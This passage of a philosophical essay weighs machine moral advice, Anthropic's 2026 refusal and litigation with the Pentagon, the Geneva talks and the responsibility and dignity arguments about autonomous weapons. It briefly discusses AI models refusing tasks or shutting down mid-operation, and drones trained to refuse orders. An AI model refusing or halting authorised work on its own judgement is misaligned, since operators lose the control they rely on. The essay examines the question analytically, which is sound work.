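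The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith updated the argument to cover machine learning in *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He drew on John Haugeland, who had complained that computers "don't give a damn". Smith called what computers do reckoning, and reserved the term judgement for thought that is committed to the world, takes responsibility for getting it right, and rests on ethical concern. A system with judgement would know that its record of a building is not the building, and would care if the record were wrong.

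Part of this no longer holds for current systems. ELIZA matched keywords, whereas a current model can discuss an unfamiliar dilemma, apply a reason from one case to another, and revise its view when someone points out an inconsistency. Given old records and new photographs of a site like the Minab school, it could report that the record was probably out of date. Outwardly, at least, it would be treating the record as a representation that has to match the world. Current models also show many of the abilities on Hills's list, but their answers vary with the wording of the question, which suggests that they use these abilities unevenly.

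Lu requires three capacities: working out one's own moral principles, intending to act on them, and revising them on reflection. He argues that current language models don't meet this standard because their designers choose and train in the values they follow. That reason seems insufficient, since parents and teachers also choose much of what a child learns to value. Still, his conditions concern what a system can do, so a future model could meet them without having any feelings.

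The other part of the argument is about having something at stake, and better performance doesn't answer it. An officer who orders a wrongful strike may lose her career and her freedom, and may lose sleep over what she did. Ramos was still writing about his mistaken order 17 years later. As far as anyone can tell, a model that recommended the same strike would lose nothing comparable, although people dispute whether anything matters to such systems.

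It is less clear why having nothing at stake should count against following a machine's advice. A stake can make people careful, but it can also make them shoot first or hide their mistakes. We consult medical textbooks, which have no stake in the outcome. If the neighbours could choose between a tormented officer who is right 80 per cent of the time and an indifferent system that is right 95 per cent of the time, many would presumably choose the system. Having something at stake matters more when deciding who should answer for the strike, because an apology or a punishment means little if the wrongdoer loses nothing by it. But a person can follow a machine's advice and still be held responsible for the strike.

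### Taking advice and giving the order

A harbour pilot guides ships through channels that their captains don't know. The captain usually follows the pilot's instructions without being able to check most of them. She still commands the ship, must step in if the pilot is plainly about to run it aground, and is generally responsible for what happens. An officer could follow a moral adviser in the same way. She would be responsible for trusting it, for the questions she asked it, and for the order she gave.

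People already seem to treat advice and delegation differently. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people advice from three chatbots on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or spend more time with one's children. When choosing whom to ask, participants most often picked the chatbot that argued from their own values but recommended the opposite decision. When they then considered new tasks, they rejected all three chatbots in 12 per cent of choices about consulting one and 38 per cent of choices about letting one act for them. The tasks were hypothetical and no lives depended on them, but the result suggests that a person can value a machine's reasoning without wanting it to act.

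Advice also allows for a second opinion. Suppose an army considers 200 strikes, of which 100 would be wrong and 100 justified, and that the earlier figures of 80 per cent for the officer and 95 per cent for the adviser still apply.

| Who must approve | Wrongful strikes that go ahead | Justified strikes that don't |
|---|---|---|
| Officer alone | 20 | 20 |
| Adviser alone | 5 | 5 |
| Both | 1 | 24 |

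Requiring both to approve a strike prevents 4 more wrongful strikes than relying on the adviser alone, but it also gives up 19 justified ones. That is worthwhile if a wrongful strike is more than 4.75 times as bad as a missed justified one. In the first example of the commander, killing the wrong man was nine times as bad as sparing the right one, so on those figures the army should require both.

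Under this arrangement, the officer defers when the adviser objects to a strike, but not when it approves one. That fits Enoch's argument about the risk of wrongdoing, because holding fire usually wrongs nobody. But if the target is about to kill people, the officer may do wrong by holding fire as well as by striking.

The extra protection disappears if the officer defers whenever the adviser approves, because the last row of the table then matches the row above it. Holbrook's participants deferred to a robot whose answers were guesses, so they would probably defer at least as often to an adviser that was usually right. Even if the moral advice were perfect, officers who never refused it would be delegating the decision to the adviser.

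An officer who defers to the adviser also has less to tell the people she harms. If a man whose family died in the strike asks why they were killed, she could say that the adviser is right 95 per cent of the time. This would explain why she trusted it, but not why his family had to die. To answer him, she would need to know the adviser's reasons and be willing to defend them as her own.

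## Anthropic's refusal and the Geneva talks: arguments for a human decision

An officer who has to explain a strike to the people it harmed needs reasons of her own. The simplest way to make sure somebody has such reasons is to require a person to make the decision. Two prominent attempts to impose this requirement came in 2026. The AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, and dozens of governments pressed for a treaty at a weapons conference in Geneva. By early December, neither attempt had produced a binding rule.

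### "All lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its model Claude, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Both restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical way to stop it.

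The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026 and gave him three days to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a status Congress created to keep adversaries from sabotaging military systems. It might instead use the Defense Production Act to make the company supply Claude without restrictions.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) refused to supply AI for fully autonomous weapons. He wrote that these weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that today's leading AI systems are "simply not reliable enough" to power them. He added that without proper oversight the weapons can't be relied on to exercise the judgement that trained troops show every day, and that the necessary guardrails don't exist yet. He offered to help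 the Pentagon make such systems more reliable, and he did not object to the partly autonomous weapons used in Ukraine.

The Pentagon replied that the government decides how its armed forces use lawful tools. Emil Michael, its chief technology officer, argued in CBS News' *Pentagon official on Anthropic AI feud* that one private company can't set the military's rules. He also said law and Pentagon policy already barred the uses that worried Anthropic, including final targeting decisions without human involvement. But he would not put such a ban in the contract, saying the military had to prepare for what China might do. A Pentagon spokesman quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* said the Pentagon did not want AI weapons "that operate without human involvement".

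Michael overstated what the policy forbids, because a commander's decision to launch can count as the human judgement that Directive 3000.09 requires. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memo from January apparently removed even that requirement.

A better argument is that elected officials, rather than a company, should set the rules. Voters can remove a president but have no say over a company's managers, and an army could hardly function if each supplier attached conditions to each operation. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, answered that operational decisions belong to the military and that his exceptions covered only broad areas of use.

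Michael stated that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of their limits. This requirement is the closest thing to a veto in the court record. A commander who had to make that call with missiles on the way would have a fair complaint. According to SecurityWeek, Michael also told an interviewer that the company was willing to make an exception for a drone swarm, but that he couldn't predict every use the military might need over the next 20 years. The judge found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in operational decisions beyond these usage limits.

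A company that refuses to sell a product for one purpose can't prevent that use if other companies will sell it. Google, OpenAI and xAI accepted the Pentagon's terms. In February, though, Claude was the only model of its kind on the Pentagon's classified networks, so Anthropic's refusal had more force than it would have today.

The Pentagon's argument concerns who may restrict the military. A government could accept it and still require a person, rather than a program, to decide whether to kill. A lawful use can also be wrong, as shooting the Afghan girl would have been if Scharre is right that the law allowed it.

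### Two courts, two answers

On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a risk under two different laws, so the company had to sue in two courts. Retired senior officers, employees of OpenAI and Google, and a group of Catholic Moral Theologians and Ethicists (2026) filed briefs supporting Anthropic.

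Judge Rita Lin ruled in San Francisco on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She doubted that officials feared sabotage, because Michael had written to Amodei "we are very close here" the day after Hegseth signed the designation. She struck down the designation and the wider bans.

The appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority thought the Pentagon had acted reasonably, given the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.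 Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The court cases are about free speech, fair procedure and the limits of two procurement laws, so neither court had to decide whether a machine may choose whom to kill. But the judges did consider whether a model's maker could interrupt a military operation. Lin found that Anthropic can't alter or shut down Claude once the military has it. This finding addresses the fear of remote sabotage, but it doesn't fully address the fear that the Washington majority described, because a model can also refuse a task because of its training. The Pentagon can test for refusals before it adopts a model, but it can't test every situation that will arise in a war.

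### Would a better model end the objection?

An objection to autonomous weapons is contingent if it depends on a fact that could change, such as how often current systems make mistakes, and permanent if it would apply even to a machine that never made any. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) makes a contingent objection to autonomous weapons, that today's models aren't reliable enough. Its objection to mass surveillance is that such surveillance violates fundamental rights, and a more accurate model would violate them just as much.

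On the company's official account, the refusal should lapse once the models are good enough. Amodei seems to accept this, since he offered to help improve them. In September, according to Reuters, the company still held that AI was not reliable enough for such weapons. It has not publicly specified an acceptable error rate. As with Rudner's hypotheses, that rate depends on how bad the mistakes are, which no test of the model can measure. Anthropic probably knows better than the Pentagon how Claude fails, but that doesn't make it a better judge of how many failures are acceptable in war.

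Amodei has given another reason for keeping the decision with humans, which would still apply if models improved. He told CBS News that a large army of drones with no human soldiers to decide on targets raises "an oversight question". The Decoder reports that his main worry about such weapons in a January essay was that they would leave too few "fingers on the button". He has also said in an interview that constitutional protections depend partly on soldiers who would disobey illegal orders.

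Suppose an illegal order needs 20 people to carry it out, each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing, and one refusal is enough to stop it. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about 12 per cent. If drones reduce the number of people needed to two, the chance rises to 81 per cent. Real refusals aren't independent, and a commander can often replace whoever refuses, but an order that needs fewer people is clearly less likely to be stopped by a refusal. A perfectly reliable drone would make the problem worse, because it would carry out the illegal order every time.

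| Reason for refusing | Would a more reliable model remove it? |
|---|---|
| Current models make too many mistakes | Yes |
| Nobody has set up proper oversight | No, but new institutions might |
| Too few people would control too much force | No |

Engineers could train the drones to refuse illegal orders. But somebody would have to decide which orders count as illegal, and every drone running the same software would obey or refuse in the same way at once. An army might also see such a drone as the "overly constrained" model that worried the judges in Washington.

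The worry about concentrated power is a good reason not to replace an army with machines that answer to a few people. It hardly applies to an automatic gun that protects a ship, since nobody could use one to seize a country. It also gives the sleeping commander's neighbours no reason to prefer an officer's decision to a machine's. We need a different argument to show that a person must decide on each strike.

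Anthropic's refusal was also a weak way of keeping humans in charge. It covered only one company's models, the company couldn't monitor compliance, and the Pentagon had other suppliers. The drone in Zaporizhzhia didn't need expensive hardware either, since its computer cost a few hundred dollars. A treaty, by contrast, would apply to every weapon a member state uses, regardless of who made the software.

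### What the states agreed in Geneva

The Geneva conference reviewed the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so a few opponents can block what most states want. Jurist, a legal news service, reports that the conference ended on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. The states asked a group of government experts to draft an instrument during 2027 and 2028, and postponed deciding whether it will be legally binding.

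The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that the law of war already governs these weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the states that wanted a binding protocol. Most participating governments thought the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. Stop Killer Robots' announcement, *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, shows how far supporters outnumbered opponents, though Jurist describes some of the 98 only as open to negotiating. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference called the outcome a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The campaigners thought the mandate was diluted and would delay a ban on weapons that target people.

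Like Michael in his reply to Anthropic, Russia treats the existing rules as sufficient. It is partly right, because the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to an attack whether a person or a program selects the target. But none of them clearly requires a person to decide on each target, so an army with a good enough machine might comply with them all while leaving the choice to software. If governments think the law already requires a human decision, they would lose little by putting that requirement in a treaty. Their reluctance suggests that they want to keep the option of letting software decide, although they may also fear what else a treaty would contain.

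The experts can start from drafts they were discussing in 2025, which called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over autonomous weapons. "Context-appropriate" is about as open to argument as "appropriate" is in the Pentagon's directive. "Control" might be a stricter requirement, because nobody can control a drone that has no radio once it has launched. But a state could adopt Wood's view that limits set beforehand are a form of control. The phrase therefore doesn't settle whether anyone must have considered the particular person or object that the weapon hits.

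The states that want a treaty could negotiate one outside the convention, as governments frustrated with it did in the 1990s when they agreed the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. The United States and Russia never joined that ban. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to leave it, because they feared a Russian attack and wanted mines to defend themselves. Similarly, the countries with most reason to want autonomous weapons could stay out of a treaty on them, and some members might leave when they felt threatened.

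### The Red Cross position

After the conference, the ICRC said it regretted the lack of a clear mandate for binding rules and repeated its call for "meaningful human control" over the use of force. Broadly, this means people must have enough understanding, time and power over a use of force to be responsible for it. Almost everyone can support the phrase because it doesn't specify how much of each is enough.

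Since 2021, the ICRC has wanted states to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects their users can't adequately predict. It would allow others under limits on what they may attack, for how long, over how large an area and in what situations, with a person able to supervise them and switch them off in time.

These rules are fairly clear about most of the weapons described so far. A ship's gun that shoots down missiles could stay in use. The drones that reportedly hunted soldiers near Chasiv Yar would be illegal because their targets were people. The Zaporizhzhia drone would break several of the rules, since nobody could switch it off and a petrol station is not military by nature.

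The ban on unpredictable weapons depends on the limits of current engineering, because engineers may learn to predict what such weapons will do. The ban on targeting people is harder to explain by technical limits, since it would apply even to a machine that distinguished soldiers from civilians perfectly. Its defenders need an argument that doesn't depend on the machine making mistakes, and they usually appeal to responsibility or dignity.

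### Sparrow's argument from responsibility

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow gave the best-known version of the argument from responsibility in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and are trying to surrender. It hasn't malfunctioned or mistaken them for someone else. It had a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would cost too much. If a person had done this, it would be a war crime, so Sparrow asks whom we could blame. His argument runs roughly as follows:

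1. An army can fight justly only if someone can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. The designers can't, if they warned the army that the aircraft might choose wrongly. The more autonomous they made it, the less they could predict or control its choices.
3. The officer who sent it can't, because her orders did not determine what it chose to attack.
4. The aircraft can't, because holding someone responsible involves being able to punish them, and a machine that cannot suffer cannot be punished.
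5. Nobody else is a plausible candidate, so it is wrong to use the aircraft.

A responsibility gap exists when nobody can fairly be held responsible. Sparrow bases the first step of his argument on the respect that soldiers owe even to their enemies. He argues that if we kill people and treat their deaths as nobody's responsibility, we treat them like vermin. He compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too young to be fully responsible and whose commanders can't fully control them.

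The third step is the easiest to doubt. Although the officer didn't choose to bomb the surrendering soldiers, she did choose to send an aircraft that might. A man who lets a dangerous dog loose in a park is responsible for the bite, even though he didn't choose the victim. If the aircraft is highly unpredictable, she can be held responsible for recklessly sending it. If its behaviour is predictable, she can be held responsible for the result, as with any other weapon.

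A responsibility gap arises only if a weapon is predictable enough for a careful officer to use but can still surprise her. Such weapons are quite possible. Suppose a weapon attacks the wrong target once in 1,000 attacks, for reasons nobody can foresee, and an army uses it for 5,000 attacks. The army should expect about five attacks on wrong targets. Its commanders can be held responsible for accepting that number, but perhaps nobody is to blame for the attack that killed a particular family.

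It is uncomfortable when nobody is to blame for a death, but this also happens without autonomous weapons. If the brakes of a well-maintained ambulance fail and it kills a pedestrian, there may be nobody to blame, and we don't conclude that hospitals should give up ambulances. Sparrow could reply that the ambulance did not select its victim, whereas the aircraft in his example did. That difference matters if the aircraft can make a choice of its own. If it is only a complicated mechanism, its error is much closer to a brake failure.

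Someone of high rank could also accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does, as the philosophers Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens have proposed. Blaming her would be less unfair because she would have volunteered. But if she had no say in how the weapon was built or used, she would still be a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for something she couldn't control. The arrangement makes sense only if she has the power to ground every aircraft of that type.

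Designers can also be responsible for some failures, since under the second step they are excused only if they tested their product honestly and warned the buyer about its limits. Amodei gave such a warning when he said that current models are not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. If the Pentagon used Claude in one anyway, then by Sparrow's reasoning the blame would shift from Anthropic to the Pentagon.

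Finally, the state itself can be held responsible. Additional Protocol I makes each side in a war responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and it may have to pay compensation for violations. A state could hardly avoid responsibility by arguing that a program isn't a member, because members launched the weapon. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed going further with "war torts", under which a state would pay for serious wrongful harm by an autonomous weapon even if nobody could prove that an individual was at fault. Bereaved families would get compensation and an official admission, and the state would have a financial reason to buy safer weapons. However, nobody would go to prison, and a rich country might treat the payments as an ordinary cost of war.

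Human decisions don't guarantee that anyone is held responsible either. People approved the Minab strike, and eight months later the Pentagon had still not published its findings. Sparrow can fairly reply that investigators could in principle find the culprits in such a case, whereas there may be none to find when a machine decides. But that difference is of little use to the families of the dead if the culprits are never named.

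Sparrow's argument therefore seems to support a condition on using autonomous weapons more than a ban. Before an army uses one, it should name a person with real power over the weapon who will answer for it, and the state should commit to compensating anyone it wrongly harms. If the army can't find anybody willing to accept these terms, there is probably a problem with the weapon.

### Killed without anyone considering it

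The argument from dignity concerns the person killed, even if he is a lawful target and nothing has gone wrong. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the United Nations, urged governments in 2013 to suspend work on weapons that could select and kill people by themselves. He thought a human being should make the decision to take a life and bear the weight of that decision. He later argued that such a weapon reduces its target to data and leaves him no chance to appeal to the humanity of anyone on the other side.

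The philosopher Peter Asaro makes a similar case in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012), drawing on the idea of a fair trial. Many people would object to a program that convicted defendants, however accurate it was, because a defendant is entitled to have a person hear the case. Asaro argues that killing in war also needs human deliberation, because a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether taking that life is justified.

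An obvious reply is that bombs and mines also kill people whom no one has considered. A pilot who bombs a bridge may know nothing about the lorry driver crossing it, and artillery crews in the First World War killed enormous numbers of men they never saw. If killing people without considering them violates their dignity, then much of the warfare of the past century did so too, and autonomous weapons are not a special case.

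Heyns and Asaro could accept that conclusion, or they could reply that the bombing is different because someone chose to bomb the bridge at that hour and could have thought about who would be on it. As for mines, most states have banned anti-personnel ones. But planners who send an autonomous weapon to a particular place for ten minutes can also think about who will be there. The objection then applies mainly to weapons that search a wide area for a long time, because nobody could have thought about their eventual victims, even as a group.

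A person may also gain little from being considered. Officers reportedly approved the Jabalia strike expecting that it might kill more than 100 civilians. They had considered those civilians, at least as a number, and it is hard to see what dignity that gave them. A soldier can also look closely at his victim and kill him out of hatred. The people at risk, like the commander's neighbours in the earlier example, might prefer an indifferent machine that makes fewer mistakes.

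A defender of dignity can answer that treatment can be degrading even when people accept it to survive, as when starving people have sold themselves into slavery. This shows that the safer option may still involve a wrong, but it doesn't entitle outsiders to choose the more dangerous option for other people.

The most persuasive part of the argument is about mercy. Orwell spared an enemy soldier because he saw him holding up his trousers, which someone firing a long-range shell would not have seen. A machine could be instructed to spare people in certain situations, but whoever wrote the instructions would have had to anticipate this one.

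The dignity argument is weakest where nobody would have seen the target anyway, and it gets stronger as the people doing the killing gain time and control. It is strongest for a prisoner in a cell. Even if a program were never wrong about guilt, a state that let it order executions would be refusing to have anyone listen to a prisoner who was present and could speak. Police officers facing an armed suspect fall in between. The dignity argument therefore gives the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people some support in close combat, but rather less when the weapon replaces an artillery barrage.

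### The lives that a ban might cost

The main moral argument on the other side is that if autonomous weapons would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, a rule forbidding them will cause avoidable civilian deaths. Arkin's belief that machines could behave better than frightened or angry soldiers is one reason to take this argument seriously.

The argument is valid, and if the difference were large and well established, I think it would defeat the objections from responsibility and dignity in most kinds of combat. But its first premise is empirical, and much of the evidence people offer for it compares the wrong things.

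Autonomous weapons should be compared with people advised by software, not with soldiers acting alone, because a ban on autonomous weapons would still allow such software. An officer could use the same sensors and model, and keep the power to refuse. In the earlier example of the moral adviser, also requiring the officer's approval prevented most of the adviser's wrongful strikes, provided that she didn't simply defer. The lives lost because of a ban would be those that a machine alone would save but a machine and a person together would not. The case for letting the machine act alone is therefore strong on a ship under missile attack, but weak for a fixed target that an army has known about for years.

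The evidence also has to cover total civilian deaths, not just deaths per strike. Suppose an army carries out 1,000 strikes that kill an average of 2 civilians each. New weapons halve that average, but they are cheap and put no pilots at risk, so the army carries out 3,000 strikes. Total deaths rise from 2,000 to 3,000. The extra strikes might shorten the war, which would count in their favour, but that needs evidence too.

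Autonomous weapons can perform well on average and still, in rare cases, fail disastrously. A thousand drones with the same faulty update might all make the same mistake at once, which a thousand soldiers are unlikely to do. Years of good results would not reveal the flaw if the conditions that trigger it had never arisen, and an enemy would look for those conditions.

Results from a careful army may not apply to others. Software that can recognise civilians in order to spare them can also recognise them in order to attack them. Ukrainian officials say the people who sent the drone at Zaporizhzhia had chosen a civilian target. Supporters of a ban can argue that it would save lives by keeping such weapons away from armies that would attack civilians. That claim is also empirical, and it depends on whether those armies would join the treaty and obey it.

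An army could collect some of the missing evidence without letting a machine kill anyone. It could run the software alongside its officers during real operations, give both the same information, and record what the software would have attacked without showing the officers its choices. Investigators would later try to establish who had been at each site. They could find out who died in strikes that the officers made but the software would not have. To identify someone whom only the software would have attacked, analysts would have to keep watching that person, and identification may often be impossible.

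The trial would have to be large. If officers choose the wrong target 2 per cent of the time and the software 1 per cent of the time, an army needs about 2,300 decisions from each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. Some of the officers would also have to see the software's advice before deciding, so that the trial compares machines with the best alternative. Outsiders would need access to the records, since an army that wants the weapons has an interest in a favourable result. The experts in Geneva have until the end of 2028 to finish their draft, which is probably enough time for a first trial if an army is willing to run one.
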